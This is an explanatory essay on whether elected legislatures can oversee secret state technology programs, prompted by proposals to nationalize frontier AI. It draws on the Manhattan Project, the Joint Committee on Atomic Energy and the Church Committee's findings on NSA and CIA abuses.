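# How well elected legislatures oversee classified technology programs

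## What would it mean for a legislature to oversee a secret technology program?

Legislative oversight is an elected legislature's monitoring of how the executive branch uses its powers and money, together with the means to change what the executive does. Most of it happens in the open. Officials publish budgets, answer questions at hearings and hand their records to auditors. But the United States built the atomic bomb, its first reconnaissance satellites and much of its electronic surveillance in secret, and few legislators knew what they were paying for. Britain and other democracies have also run secret programs. Overseeing such a program means holding officials to account for work that legislators are not allowed to discuss with voters.

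Legislative oversight of secret programs bears on current proposals to nationalize frontier AI, which would move ownership or direct control of the most capable AI systems from companies to the state. One argument for nationalization is that a state-run program answers to elected representatives, and through them to voters, while a company does not. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the government to take over the two leading American AI companies if they fail financially and turn them into national laboratories "operated under democratic control". They argue that Congress already manages a $200 billion research portfolio and could watch the laboratories more rigorously than venture capitalists have. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a partial version, in which the public would take half the stock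 of the AI companies. His reason, according to Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, is democratic control through voting shares.

The other half of the claim has support from within the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked on television who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he replied "No one. Honestly, no one." He was arguing for regulation, not for nationalization. Courts, regulators and shareholders can still hold a company to account, and a legislature can bind it by statute. The claim is therefore a comparison, and it depends heavily on how well legislatures actually oversee what the state runs.

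Schneier and Sanders expect nationalized models to be open and transparent. If a government ran the laboratories that way, most of the secrecy problem would disappear. But an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 already provides for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of frontier models, according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

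### How official secrecy works

Governments classify information to make it less likely that a foreign state or an unauthorized person will obtain it and use it to do harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. In the United States, the president sets most of the rules. The main one is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in August 2025, the date of the Information Security Oversight Office's *Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

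Under the order, an authorized official may classify information that belongs to one of eight categories, including weapons systems, intelligence methods, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. A document is classified as Confidential if disclosure is expected to cause "damage," Secret if it is expected to cause "serious damage," and Top Secret if it is expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage."

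A document's classification level does little to determine who may read it. To read it, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that he or she is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know", meaning that the person's official duties require this particular information. Whoever holds the information must decide whether that need exists. A Top Secret clearance therefore gives access to very little by itself. An engineer who builds a satellite's radio may have no access to the designs for its camera, though both have the same classification level. This is a nuisance for the engineer but a more serious problem for an overseer, who must have some idea that information exists before showing a need for it.

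When ordinary clearance rules seem too weak, a handful of senior officials, such as the secretary of defense, may create a special access program, which is a classified program with stricter limits on access than its classification level would normally bring. Under the order, they are to keep such programs to "an absolute minimum" and limit each to a reasonably small number of people. If a program is extraordinarily sensitive, the agency may admit only one person from the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system. The Department of Defense (2024) reissued its policy on these programs under the same order. The Federation of American Scientists, describing a Pentagon instruction, says a program may be divided into compartments, sub-compartments and projects, in descending order. It also distinguishes acknowledged programs, whose existence officials may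 admit, from unacknowledged ones, whose existence is classified.

A secret program in this last sense differs in kind from an ordinary program with some secret details. The radar performance of a publicly known fighter aircraft may be Top Secret, but anyone can learn that the aircraft exists, which company makes it and roughly what it costs. The Obama administration's order favors this arrangement. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified, and where the secret part is small they should, if practicable, move it to a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate. Outsiders then know what they are missing and can ask about it, whereas a legislator who has not heard of an unacknowledged program does not know to ask.

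The order also forbids officials to classify anything to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. The rule is good, but only people with access to the information can notice a breach. They may challenge a classification, and an appeal goes to a panel of officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the president's national security staff. An agency head who loses may appeal to the president. Everyone who rules on these challenges works for the executive branch, so the branch whose conduct is in question also decides how much of it the public may see.

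### Accountability, control and transparency

Politicians call almost anything they approve of "accountable", so the word is of little use for testing a claim. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens gave it a narrower meaning so that critics who complained of an accountability deficit in the European Union could establish whether one existed. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor may be an official or an agency, and the forum may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

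Accountability, on Bovens's definition, requires an obligation, so an agency that briefs legislators only when it chooses to is just supplying information. The same is true of a briefing after which the agency could face no consequences. Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include sanctions. Bovens sides with those who include them, because the possibility of a sanction, rather than its actual use, separates being held to account from a non-committal provision of information. The consequences can be mild or informal. A forum may block a decision, a minister may have to resign, or an official may simply have an unpleasant time in front of television cameras. A closed hearing has no cameras, so the legislature loses one of the penalties that are easier to impose.

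Control is a broader idea than accountability. It includes orders, laws and financial incentives that direct conduct in advance, whether or not anyone explains anything. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* places accountability basically after the event, though it accepts that a forum may monitor an actor at work and that policy-makers may anticipate being held to account. A legislature can have control without accountability, or accountability without control. Legislators who cut a secret budget line by a tenth without learning what the money buys have exercised control and received no account. If a committee hears a full and honest explanation ten years later, it has the account, but too late to influence what the agency did.

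Bovens treats transparency as an aid to accountability rather than a form of it, because an agency can publish a great deal of data without ever facing a body that questions it. His definition also does not require the forum to meet in public. A closed committee that hears everything, debates it and can stop the program would meet every element of the definition. A state-run program can therefore be secret and still be accountable to the legislature. It is harder to say whether the program is also accountable to voters.

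### Five tests

Voters come into Bovens's account through a chain. They delegate power to representatives; in a parliamentary system the representatives delegate most of it to ministers, and the ministers to civil servants. Accounts travel back the other way. A legislature thus has two roles, as the forum that questions the executive and as an actor that answers to voters at elections. The argument for nationalization needs both links to hold. (American voters also elect the president, who commands the agencies, and a defender of nationalization could rest the case on that. But voters cannot judge a president on a program they have never heard of either.)

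Putting the definition and the chain together gives five questions to ask about any program:

1. Does the legislature know of the program?
2. Does it understand the program?
3. Can it judge the program independently?
4. Does it have the power to change the program?
5. Can voters judge the legislature's performance?

Knowledge corresponds to Bovens's duty to inform, so it should rest on an obligation and not on an agency's goodwill. Power corresponds to what he calls consequences, though he allows that the forum that finds the fault need not impose the penalty itself. Audit offices, for example, usually cannot enforce their recommendations and rely on parliament to press the minister. In a secret program this arrangement may fail, because the people who find the fault may not be allowed to tell the people who could act on it.

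Bovens requires only that the forum can pose questions and pass judgment, so understanding and independence go somewhat beyond his text. A legislator who does not understand how a system works can ask only the questions that officials have prepared him to ask, and a committee that gets all its facts from a program's managers will tend to reach the same judgment as those managers. Independence was a concern before 1976, when subcommittees of the armed services committees nominally oversaw the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Many observers thought these subcommittees were too close to the agencies to be objective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018).

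People also disagree about the purpose of intelligence oversight. The Congressional Research Service found that some think the committees exist mainly to give agencies authority and direction so that they perform better, while others see the committees as a counterweight to the president or a check on the agencies themselves. A committee that secures generous funding for a working satellite has done well on the first view but may have done nothing on the others. The democratic argument for nationalization relies on those other views.

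An ordinary purchase shows what passing looks like. A defense ministry might want 100 transport aircraft and put the number, price and delivery dates in its published budget. The legislature knows of the purchase because the ministry cannot get the money without asking. Its members can easily understand the plan because the aircraft must carry a certain load over a certain distance, and anyone can compare the price with that of the older model. They can also judge the plan independently, because the losing manufacturer will criticize the winning aircraft, auditors will check the costs, and retired pilots will write to the newspapers. If the legislators are unconvinced, they can cut the order to 60 or withhold money until the aircraft passes its trials. They do this in recorded votes, so a voter who thinks the aircraft is a waste can find out how her representative voted and support someone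 else.

The purchase would still pass if the aircraft carried a secret anti-missile device whose details were in a classified addendum. Passing does not guarantee a sensible result. Legislators may buy a bad aircraft because the factory is in their district, and voters can see that too, though some will approve.

In the example, people outside the legislature do much of the work. Bovens counts at least five kinds of forum around a public body: political ones (including the press), courts, auditors, professional peers, and interest groups. They give legislators information and arguments that no committee staff could produce alone. Classification removes or weakens most of these forums. It also worsens what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding out who in a large organization contributed what to a decision. Compartments are meant to ensure that few people see the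 whole program, so a legislator looking for the responsible official may meet a series of people who each truthfully say they knew only part of it.

### A biased record

These tests are hard to apply to history because failures of secret oversight tend to become public, through leaks, court cases and scandals, while most successes stay secret. If a committee chair objects in a closed meeting and the agency drops its plan, there may be nothing for a newspaper to report, and both sides may have good reasons to keep quiet.

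Some oversight failures also stay hidden, and the worst may be the best hidden, so it would be premature to infer that oversight works better than its reputation. The Congressional Research Service traces the congressional inquiries of the 1970s to press reports about the CIA's activities, not to the subcommittees that were supposed to be watching the agency. If reporters had missed the story, that period might now seem uneventful.

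The public record can make oversight look much worse or much better than it is, as two invented examples show. Suppose a legislature oversees 100 secret programs, 70 well and 30 badly. If half the failures but only a tenth of the successes become public, the record holds 15 failures and 7 successes, which suggests a failure rate of about 68 percent when the true rate is 30. Now suppose the legislature oversees 40 programs well and 60 badly. If officials conceal all but 5 of the failures, and committee members, who like to advertise good work, get 15 of the successes released, the record suggests a failure rate of 25 percent when the true rate is 60. Outsiders cannot correct for these distortions because they don't know the real disclosure rates.

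The passage of time makes only some secret records public. Under the Obama administration's order, an official who cannot set an earlier date marks a document for release after 10 years, or after up to 25 if its sensitivity requires. The identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction may stay secret for longer. In 2000 Congress created the Public Interest Declassification Board to promote the fullest possible public access to the record of national security decisions, but the board only advises the executive (*Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024*, 2025). The best-documented cases are therefore mostly old, and Congress has changed its oversight arrangements since then.

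Public rules and opened archives are less affected by the bias toward cases that became scandals. Many of the rules that govern oversight are public, and they limit what legislators could have done even in programs that no outsider has heard of. For example, a member whom the rules barred from a program could not have overseen it well. Where a government has opened most of its files on a program, historians can establish what legislators learned and when, whether or not anything went wrong. Scandals can still show how a failure happened and which safeguard failed, but they are a poor guide to how often failures happen.

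## What did Congress know about the atomic bomb, and how did it oversee the program afterwards?

Congress paid for the atomic bomb, although nearly all members voted for the money without knowing what it was for. President Roosevelt approved full-scale work on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the bomb, on December 28, 1942. A report submitted that month had itemized half a billion dollars in costs, but according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program, the final cost was more than $2 billion. By February 1945 about 120,000 people worked on the project at sites around the country. The Army could not hide an operation that large, so it kept the purpose secret.

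### Hiding the money

At first officials avoided asking Congress for anything new. They used money it had already given the Army under a general heading for engineering work, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history. Robert Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, named a second source, the "Expediting Production" budget line, which he supervised as under secretary of war. Anyone reading that phrase in a wartime budget would have thought of tanks or shells. Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who searched the archives for the money, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* (2024) that she would have passed over it too.

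General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, applied the need-to-know rule to legislators as to everyone else. Nobody was to get access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position", so a member of Congress had no more right to the secret than a colonel in another branch of the Army.

In 1943, a Senate committee led by Harry Truman that looked for waste in war spending decided to inspect the Manhattan Project's installation near Pasco, Washington. The War Department blocked the visit. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, then persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. When a Washington Post columnist wrote that the committee was about to investigate a "half-a-billion dollar" project, the government's Office of Censorship had the article withdrawn before it circulated widely.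 Truman learned what the money was for when he became president in April 1945.

### Who knew

By early 1944 project leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, more than the existing engineering budget could cover. They needed Congress to provide the money, which meant telling a few of its members about the project. Roosevelt told Stimson to brief the leaders of both parties with the help of General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office.

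On February 18 the three men went to the office of Sam Rayburn, the speaker of the House, where the majority and minority leaders joined them. Stimson gave the history and the cost, Bush explained the science and the weapon's likely destructive power, and Marshall described how it might help win the war. The three congressmen pledged their full support and promised to steer the money through committee without revealing its purpose. In June Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators: the two party leaders and the two senior members of the appropriations subcommittee for the military.

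That makes seven legislators out of 531. Statecraft puts the number at eight and the sum that Congress approved in 1944 at $800 million; Edmondson herself says "seven or eight". In their 1961 study of Congress's postwar atomic committee, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal wrote that four men knew the secret and passed the requests along, the chairmen of the Appropriations and Military Affairs committees in each house. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) repeats their account. But in February 1945 Patterson advised Stimson to consult the leaders he had already briefed "and also the chairmen of the Appropriations Committees". Patterson probably would not have listed those chairmen separately if they had been running the arrangement for years, so the official history's list of seven looks more reliable.

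A larger group beyond these seven knew that something big was going on. Patterson and Marshall had told the House subcommittee on military appropriations, off the record, that a secret project explained why the two budget lines were so large. Other members heard rumors of waste from their constituents. Patterson reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress, partly because members could get no official information.

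The seven legislators knew about the program and could in principle have refused the money, but they were much less able to judge it. Senator Elmer Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard the word "fission" before his briefing, and Rayburn later said he had not heard of Bush. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. So the legislators had no adviser in the room and could not consult one afterwards. They had to decide whether to trust Stimson and Marshall, as most people in 1944 would have. Edmondson read the floor debates on the military spending bill and found that nobody asked about "expediting production".

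### Engel's objection

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, caused the War Department more trouble than anyone else in Congress did. He often inspected military sites at his own expense to look for waste. He noticed the project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because the Army would not let him in. Patterson persuaded him to put off a visit for about a year.

In February 1945 the War Department wanted to move more money into "Expediting Production". Patterson told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had spent $1.2 billion so far, declined to answer several other questions, and met no opposition. Soon afterwards John Taber, a Republican on the subcommittee, told Patterson that Engel was very angry that the department had refused to give him any details. On February 24 Patterson and Groves went to see Engel, Taber and a third Republican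 appropriator. Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that eminent scientists backed it and the country's most capable companies were building it. He also reproached Engel for dictating a letter about the project to a stenographer.

Engel replied that an appropriator had a duty to ask what the department was spending public money on, and threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. The threat was serious because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report within days. Patterson proposed giving him a rough breakdown of the cost of land, housing, roads and the like, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Stimson and Taber persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor, in return for a promise that he could see some of the outer installations.

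Engel could have found waste in the I-beams and housing contracts without understanding physics or learning that the product was a bomb. But because he did not know the project's purpose, he could not judge whether its total cost was reasonable, and his only real leverage was to complain in public about a secret that he had some reason to think was important to the war.

Stimson and Groves concluded that more members of Congress would soon ask questions, so they traveled to Oak Ridge on April 10 to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen". In May, after a delay caused by Roosevelt's death, Groves and the district engineer showed five members of the House Appropriations Committee around the site for two days. The group included Engel, Taber and the committee's chairman, Clarence Cannon. They came back convinced that the Army had spent the money well and ready to support the next year's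 budget. Groves later wrote that they had asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson warns that some of his stories should be treated with skepticism. A delegation of senators saw the plants in Washington state only after Japan had surrendered.

The visit was a form of oversight, but the program's managers chose what the visitors saw, and the bomb was three months from use. Voters had no part in any of it. Defenders can fairly reply that this was a world war, that elected leaders of both parties consented, and that wider disclosure might have reached Germany. (Soviet agents were already getting information from inside the laboratories.) The precedent is more worrying for a peacetime program that runs for decades, which is what Congress faced after Hiroshima.

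### A committee with its own rights

Congress first had to decide who would own the technology. A bill drafted by the War Department would have kept the military closely involved in atomic energy. Truman's administration supported it and then backed away, and Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, wrote an alternative that put a civilian agency in charge. McMahon argued that Congress must have "the means of watching over" this agency. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, therefore created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and an 18-member congressional committee to oversee it, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

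The two houses barely debated the committee, and the act left much about it unsettled, including who would chair it. Each house supplied nine members, and no more than five could come from the same party. Party leaders tended to pick senior people and made sure that some also sat on the armed services and foreign relations committees. Members could stay indefinitely and did not have to give up another committee to join, so turnover was low. Chet Holifield of California joined at the start and was chairman in 1961.

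The committee's most important right came from the act's requirement that the Atomic Energy Commission "keep the joint committee fully and currently informed" of its activities. Unlike the briefings of 1944, this was a legal duty and did not depend on whether officials needed money that year. "Currently" mattered as much as "fully" because members insisted on hearing about decisions while they were still pending. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Department of Defense's atomic work and required every other agency to supply whatever atomic information the committee requested.

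Senator Stuart Symington's experience shows how much this right mattered. He served for 18 years on the Armed Services Committee, which authorized the armed forces, without learning how many atomic weapons the country had, where they were, or even how the Pentagon bought them. The military also refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept atomic weapons overseas. He found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. His experience suggests that the Joint Committee had good access to this information but the rest of Congress did not. Before he joined, he could not have told his voters much about the country's most destructive weapons, even in general terms.

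The Joint Committee could also act on what it knew by reporting legislation, a power that no other permanent joint committee of modern times has had. All bills that mainly concerned atomic energy went to it, and it sent identical reports to the House and the Senate. If the two chambers still passed different versions, the committee's members made up the conference that reconciled them, but only four of the annual authorization bills between 1958 and 1977 needed a conference.

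Its control over programs and money grew in stages. From 1955 it wrote annual bills authorizing the commission's construction projects, and from 1963 these covered everything that the commission did. Its senators held the confirmation hearings for commissioners. From 1951 it also had a version of the legislative veto, a procedure that lets Congress block an executive action without passing a new law. Before the commission could share restricted atomic data with another country, for example, it had to put the proposal before the committee for 30 days while Congress was in session. The committee often got its way just because the procedure existed. (The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that legislative vetoes of this sort are unconstitutional, so Congress could not give a successor the same power.)

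The committee had about 20 staff at any one time, while Congress had limited most other committees to four professionals and six clerks. The staff worked in loose groups for military, civilian and legal matters, and the committee could hire consultants at whatever salary it thought fit. It could also borrow people and facilities from the agencies it oversaw. This was useful for learning how a reactor worked, but relying on an agency's experts may also lead an overseer to adopt the agency's assumptions.

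We have no direct measure of how well the committee's members understood the technology, but they had the time and staff to learn it, and a long-serving member had outlasted several chairmen of the commission. Green and Rosenthal found that relatively few other members of Congress knew much about atomic energy or had a strong interest in it. Congress therefore tended to defer to the committee, and almost always followed it when its members were united, even against the administration.

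### Overseer or promoter?

Green and Rosenthal judged the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation". They also thought its essence was a "positive sense of mission". Its members believed in atomic energy and wanted more of it, and the committee was powerful partly because they agreed on this.

The committee did change decisions. In 1962 the political scientist H. L. Nieburg wrote that it had been credited with saving the nuclear submarine Nautilus from hostile senior naval officers, with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, and with almost all of the developments in domestic atomic power. The credit for the hydrogen bomb may be generous, since the committee could only press the president to order it. But from 1957 it used authorization bills to start projects that the executive opposed, and it refused budget ceilings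 that would have ruled out programs it wanted. Green and Rosenthal concluded that if ordinary committees had overseen the program, the country would almost certainly have invested substantially less in atomic energy and would have had less advanced technology.

Nieburg's list of interventions includes none that stopped or slowed a program. In its early years, the committee generally defended the Atomic Energy Commission against critics in Congress, especially the House Appropriations Committee. In one budget fight, it kept the Senate in session until dawn to get a compromise that the commission could accept. According to Green and Rosenthal, after 1949 the committee urged a "willing but cautious" commission to expand.

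Some of the committee's members were uneasy about this closeness. Representative Craig Hosmer complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which policy matters belonged to the committee and which to the commission. Symington was shocked by the influence of Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, whose nuclear ships and submarines cost billions of dollars.

The committee's bitter fights with the executive count against the charge that it was the agency's mouthpiece. Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953, withheld information, arguing that he was also the president's confidential adviser. Senator Clinton Anderson led the opposition to him, and in 1958 Strauss turned down another term. The committee agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after he assured it that he shared its view of how the commission should run. But the committee was fighting for information and a faster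 civilian power program, so it still shared the program's aims even though it was independent of the officials who ran it.

This mattered most when the question was whether the technology was safe. The committee's published hearings cover the health effects of nuclear energy and waste management, according to Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a guide to the collection. But the Congressional Research Service dates the first real doubts about the committee's commitment to promoting nuclear power to the early 1970s, when some members began to share the wider concern about reactor safety and public health. By then Congress had been encouraging civilian reactors for more than 15 years. The committee had long had the staff and the legal right to investigate the reactors' dangers, so a lack of access cannot explain the delay.

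Other members of Congress were badly placed to make up for it, because they usually saw one bill that the committee and the executive had already agreed on, instead of competing proposals. Green and Rosenthal described the committee, which had close ties to the program, as largely exempt from congressional control and from direct accountability to Congress.

### Why Congress abolished it

The pressure came mainly from the civilian program, where much of the work was public. Once commercial reactors produced electricity, safety groups could criticize them without a clearance. They argued that the Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 President Ford signed a law that replaced the commission with two agencies, one to regulate and one to do research and development. The committee had much the same conflict, and it had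 lost the agency its position depended on.

The Joint Committee was also becoming divided, as some members wanted to turn it into a general energy committee and others resisted. In October 1974 the House gave another committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and activists in both parties complained that it had failed to deal with the spread of nuclear technology abroad. House Democrats who wanted to slow nuclear development stripped it of power in January 1977, and both chambers abolished it on August 5 of that year.

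People who wanted stronger oversight of intelligence still saw the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model. Senator Mike Mansfield had cited it in two speeches as the precedent for a joint committee on intelligence, according to the CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (2005), a set of notes that the agency later released. The 9/11 Commission suggested the same model in 2004, but the Senate left it out of the reforms it adopted that October. Both chambers had already copied the committee's most important phrase, "fully and currently informed", into the 1970s rules for their separate intelligence committees.

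## What did the Church Committee find, and why had Congress not known?

In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church of Idaho documented decades of abuse by American intelligence agencies. The agencies had copied citizens' telegrams, opened their mail and given drugs to people without their knowledge. Very few members of Congress had known about this, although four committees were responsible for overseeing the CIA. Unlike the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, these committees had no legal right to information and had only a handful of aides.

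### Taking the CIA on faith

After Congress created the CIA in 1947, the armed services and appropriations committees of each house took on its oversight without a formal vote, according to the CIA's *The Agency and the Hill* (2008), a history by former CIA inspector general L. Britt Snider. The chairmen picked a few colleagues they trusted and formed informal subcommittees with one or two aides each. The Senate Armed Services group had five members in 1951 and met once that year. Members usually kept no transcripts. They had nowhere to store secret papers, so they handed their documents back to the CIA, along with their own notes. The director saved the most sensitive matters for private talks with individual chairmen, which often left no record.

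In 1956 Senator Mike Mansfield asked the Senate to replace this arrangement with a joint committee that would have its own professional staff. During the debate he asked Leverett Saltonstall, the senior Republican on Armed Services, how often the overseers met the CIA. Saltonstall said at least twice a year in his committee and once in Appropriations. He said CIA officials were willing to answer questions, but he was reluctant to seek information "which I personally would rather not have". Richard Russell, who chaired Armed Services, had already written that Congress must take some of the agency's work on faith. The Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal, 59 to 27. When the CIA's director offered in 1973 to brief John Stennis, who had succeeded Russell as chairman, on a major operation, Stennis replied, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know," according to the Senate history page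 *Church Committee Created*.

CIA officials tended to blame Congress for the lack of oversight. Walter Pforzheimer, the agency's legislative counsel in the early years, recalled that "we couldn't get them to sit still and listen", and successive directors asked the subcommittees to meet more often. One House aide wondered why, since the agency always got all the money it requested. But Allen Dulles, the director from 1953 to 1961, wanted more meetings partly to head off Mansfield's proposed committee, whose permanent staff might have probed deeply into operations, and he lobbied President Eisenhower against it. The agency also refused to give Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, meaningful access to its records, and the auditors gave up in July 1962.

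The overseers did learn some important secrets. In early 1961 Dulles told two House subcommittees, one of them in considerable detail, about the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Of the members who knew beforehand, only Senator William Fulbright is on record as objecting. By 1965 the four subcommittees were holding 34 meetings a year with the agency. But in 1971, when a public row broke out over the CIA's secret war in Laos, the Senate Armed Services subcommittee did not meet at all.

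Congress paid even less attention to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. President Truman had set it up in 1952 by a top secret directive, and no statute defined its powers. Snider, who investigated the NSA for Church before writing the CIA's history, recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that the Senate Armed Services and Appropriations committees each had one staff member cleared for NSA information. Both committees had budget figures but nothing on oversight. Neither aide knew of anything the agency had done that might cause concern, and Snider was told that "they focus on foreign targets."

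### The "family jewels"

The old system began to fail during Watergate, the scandal that started with a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices in June 1972. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, learned that his agency had developed photographs for White House operatives who were planning a different burglary. Outraged, he ordered his staff to report anything in the agency's past that might cause trouble. The inspector general collected 693 pages, later known as the "family jewels". They described mail opening, surveillance of Americans, drug experiments on unwitting subjects, and contacts with organized crime about plans to kill Fidel Castro.

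William Colby, who succeeded Schlesinger that year, told four of the overseers about the collection: Senators Stennis and Stuart Symington, and Representatives Edward Hébert and Lucien Nedzi. This was more than a year before the public learned of it. Only Nedzi asked to see the collection, and after reading it he took no further action in his subcommittee. Even Symington, who had already found out how much officials had kept from him about atomic weapons, relied on Colby's assurance that the abuses were over. Nedzi told an interviewer in 1973 that the scope of real congressional oversight was still "unformed and uncertain".

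On December 22, 1974, the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on the antiwar movement at home. Congress was already angry about the agency's interference in Chilean politics. It had just passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which President Ford signed on December 30. The amendment required the president to approve each covert action and report it to six congressional committees. The Senate subcommittees overseeing the CIA tried to keep control by questioning its director, William Colby, in January and releasing the transcript, but they had so few records that they could not show what they had done over the years.

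The Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a new committee, which had six Democrats and five Republicans. It could issue subpoenas, and Ford promised that the White House would cooperate, but declassified papers show that the White House and the CIA tried to limit what the senators could see (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2015, *Church Committee Faced White House Attempts to Curb CIA Probe*). The committee was still far better equipped than its predecessors. Its staff peaked at 150, and its 16 months of work involved some 800 witnesses, 110,000 documents, 126 full committee meetings and 40 subcommittee hearings (U.S. Senate Historical Office, *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*). It held most of its hearings behind closed doors and made 96 recommendations.

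### SHAMROCK: copied telegrams

In August 1945, Army officers asked three telegraph companies to let them keep copying foreign governments' telegrams, as they had under wartime censorship. The companies' lawyers advised against it. According to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the executives agreed anyway, provided that the attorney general would protect them. In December 1947, James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, assured two of the companies that they would not face prosecution but warned that he could not bind his successors.

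The program, codenamed SHAMROCK, passed to the NSA in 1952 and ran until May 15, 1975. In its last two or three years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The committee thought it was probably the largest government interception program ever to affect Americans.

SHAMROCK also changed a great deal without approval from anyone outside the NSA. At first couriers carried away so much paper tape and microfilm that analysts probably could not have selected messages by their content. RCA, one of the three companies, began storing its traffic on magnetic tape in 1963, and by 1964 the NSA could sort that traffic electronically and pick out the telegrams of particular Americans. An overseer who had approved the program in 1950 would not have approved the same program the agency was running in 1965. The companies never asked what the NSA did with the tapes, and the NSA never told them.

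Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman had known of SHAMROCK. A few members of Congress had learned of it in June 1948, when Forrestal's office told the chairmen of both judiciary committees about its position with the companies and asked for an amendment that would have made the original program legal. The Senate committee approved the amendment in a closed session, but not unanimously, so it let the chairman decide whether to send it to the floor. The Pentagon's representative said he did not want the matter discussed there, and the bill apparently went no further. The executive branch preferred to continue without a law rather than have a public debate, and the interception went on for almost 27 more years.

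Church's staff struggled to find any of this. Snider and a colleague spent weeks interviewing retired NSA employees, who complained of nothing worse than parking spaces and false time sheets. In May 1975 a presidential commission gave the committee the "family jewels," which mentioned a New York office where the NSA copied telegrams. The NSA at first offered to explain this only to Church and the vice chairman, John Tower. It briefed Snider after a leak to the New York Times in August, and in September Tordella told him the rest at home.

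The Ford administration objected to publishing the findings, but the committee voted to do so, and Church read them into the record on November 6. The committee had up to 150 staff but nearly missed Congress's own involvement, because the documents about the 1948 amendment turned up only in April 1976, while the final report was at the printer.

### MINARET: lists of names

A watch list is a set of names and phrases that analysts use to select messages from intercepted traffic. In the early 1960s the NSA began adding some Americans to its lists, mainly to follow travel to Cuba and to detect threats to the president. In October 1967 the Army asked whether foreign governments were influencing antiwar and Black Power groups, and other agencies began sending names. About 1,200 Americans appeared on this list over the next six years, roughly 950 of them at the request of the Federal Bureau of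 Investigation (FBI). The NSA distributed about 2,000 reports to other agencies. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the protesters, and most of the intercepted messages were private and of little value. One of them mentioned a senator's wife. From 1970 to 1973 the NSA also ran a drug trafficking list with 450 American names.

In July 1969 the NSA gave the civil disturbance list a charter and the codename MINARET. Analysts were to mark the reports Top Secret, leave off the usual serial numbers and omit any mention of the agency. The NSA said it was protecting its sources. The committee accepted that this was one concern but concluded that the agency also wanted to hide its part in work beyond its normal mission.

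At least two attorneys general and two secretaries of defense knew in general terms that the NSA was monitoring Americans, and none of them stopped it. The board of agency representatives that normally set the NSA's priorities never formally approved the watch list. MINARET ended mainly because of the courts. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, and in 1973 a criminal case threatened to expose the list. A new NSA director, Lew Allen, suspended the reports that August, and in October Attorney General Elliot Richardson told him that the legality of the practice was questionable. Congress had no part in the decision. As the committee pointed out, no statute expressly prohibited the watch list, so a later administration could have restarted it.

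### Drugs and poisons

The CIA's drug research under the codename MKULTRA, which began in 1953 and lasted at least a decade, is harder to measure. The agency had tested drugs on people without their knowledge, and its inspector general included such experiments in the "family jewels". But Colby wrote to the Church Committee that there were signs someone had destroyed records on drugs and on chemical and bacteriological agents in November 1972. Without those records, it is hard to establish how many people the agency drugged. An attentive committee in the 1950s might have seen information that the Church Committee could not have recovered in 1975, even with full access.

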